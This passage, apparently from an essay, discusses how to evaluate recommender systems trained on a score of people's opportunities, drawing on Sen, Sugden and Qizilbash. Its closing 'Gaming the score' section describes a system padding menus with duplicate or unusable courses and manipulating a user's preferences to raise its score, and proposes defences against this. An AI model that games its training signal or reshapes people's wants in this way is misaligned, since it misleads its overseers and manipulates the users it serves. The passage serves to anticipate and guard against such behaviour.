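The most important check is a test on randomly chosen people whose data is all kept out of training. The evaluator gives a random half of them an extra option, and the system has to predict in advance the gap in take-up between the two halves. If it predicts 25 percentage points and the evaluator measures 10, the training signal no longer tracks what people lack. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a measured gap of 20 would not be evidence against the prediction.

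The evaluator has to split the records by person, not by occasion, because a system trained on someone's Monday can partly predict her Tuesday. The evaluator also needs new people for each version of the system, because developers who adjust it after seeing the results are in effect training on the sample, even if they never feed it to the software.

Another check is to ask people whether they can use the options credited to a system. A course added by an app is only a resource, and conversion factors determine what a person can do with it. In an example from London and Heidari, an older person whose legs have weakened may no longer be able to live safely in a two-storey house, although the house hasn't changed. The evaluator should ask a random sample of people about a particular evening, including whether they could pay for the course, get there and get home. If an app adds ten courses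 and the typical person could use two, the score should rise by no more than the value of two courses.

The evaluator should also watch for menus that grow while take-up does not. If the average menu goes from 5 courses to 15 and enrolment stays at 8%, the system may be padding its menus. But unused options can be valuable, like the food a fasting person declines, so flat take-up is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. The evaluator can start by comparing the number of options with the expected best. If only the number rises, the new courses are probably copies or courses nobody would choose. If both rise but people report they can't use the new courses, the system's model of people's circumstances is probably wrong.

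### Sugden's objection

Some economists doubt that anyone should score freedom in this way. Robert Sugden once argued, in *Measuring Opportunity*, for measuring how far a person could satisfy preferences in general, whatever they turned out to be, because real people often lack stable or consistent preferences. But the subtitle of his *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003) refers to "the impossibility of measuring it". *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010) argues that measures based on the contents of a person's opportunity set miss the open-ended side of opportunity, which liberals should value.

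An option record has this limitation. It can list every course in the catalogue, but not the class a woman might start with her neighbours or the trade she might invent. A system rewarded for listed options could fill her evenings with courses and leave her less time for anything nobody thought to list.

Sugden's alternative, which he calls opportunity as mutual advantage, doesn't require anyone to specify what is in the set. It treats people as responsible for their choices rather than requiring them to be rational, and frames fair distribution in terms of real income. For a builder, this suggests giving people money or control over the system instead of options the system has chosen for them. But money alone would not have helped many of the Seattle families, who also needed someone to deal with landlords.

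Sugden also objects that Sen's capability approach may let society or theorists judge what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that this objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen, which Sen himself criticizes for leaving too little room for liberty, but has less force against a broad reading. The approach doesn't require a fixed list of valuable capabilities, either. According to *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, Sen gives examples but declines to draw up a definitive list, whereas the philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers one.

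Sen can leave the list open because he is describing how to think about freedom, but a builder has to specify one so that software can calculate the score. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a training signal than to Sen's theory.

Refusing to score freedom still imposes a view. A recommender trained on clicks already favours whatever it has shown people most, and nobody had to defend that choice. But this flaw in the existing signal doesn't show that a freedom score would be better.

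A stronger reply is that the three uses depend on a list to different degrees. Correcting inferred preferences needs only the options the app offers, and it makes the system less confident about what people want. Setting limits needs a list of losses to prevent, which can be short and public. Rewarding gains needs a value for everything the system might add, and Sugden's objection is hard to answer in that case.

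A builder can reduce the problem by letting people add to the list and by leaving some of their time and money outside the system's control. A low score should never be a reason to remove an option. Otherwise a system could hide a course because the formula gives it no value, which is the kind of restriction Sugden fears.

### Gaming the score

Any score that affects training also gives the system an incentive to raise it without helping anyone. The system could split one welding course into three or offer classes at hours when nobody can come. Merging similar options and asking people which options they can use will catch much of this.

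Changing what people want is harder to detect. Under the expected-best rule, a menu's score rises if the person comes to like the options already on it. An app that persuaded the woman to love pottery, so that it was worth 6 to her in either case, would raise the score of a menu of bookkeeping and pottery from 3.5 to 6 without adding an option. To prevent this, the builder can calculate the score from values measured before the system began to influence her, or from the wants of similar people who don't use it. But people's tastes also change for good reasons, and a score based on her old values would give the app no credit for offering a course she had come to want after talking to a friend.

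The simplest defence is to use the score for monitoring and keep it out of training, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend for their own measure. Training then doesn't directly push the system to raise the score, but the developers may still have a reason to raise it if their bonuses or the product's launch depend on the result. Someone other than the developers should therefore draw the held-back sample and choose the questions.
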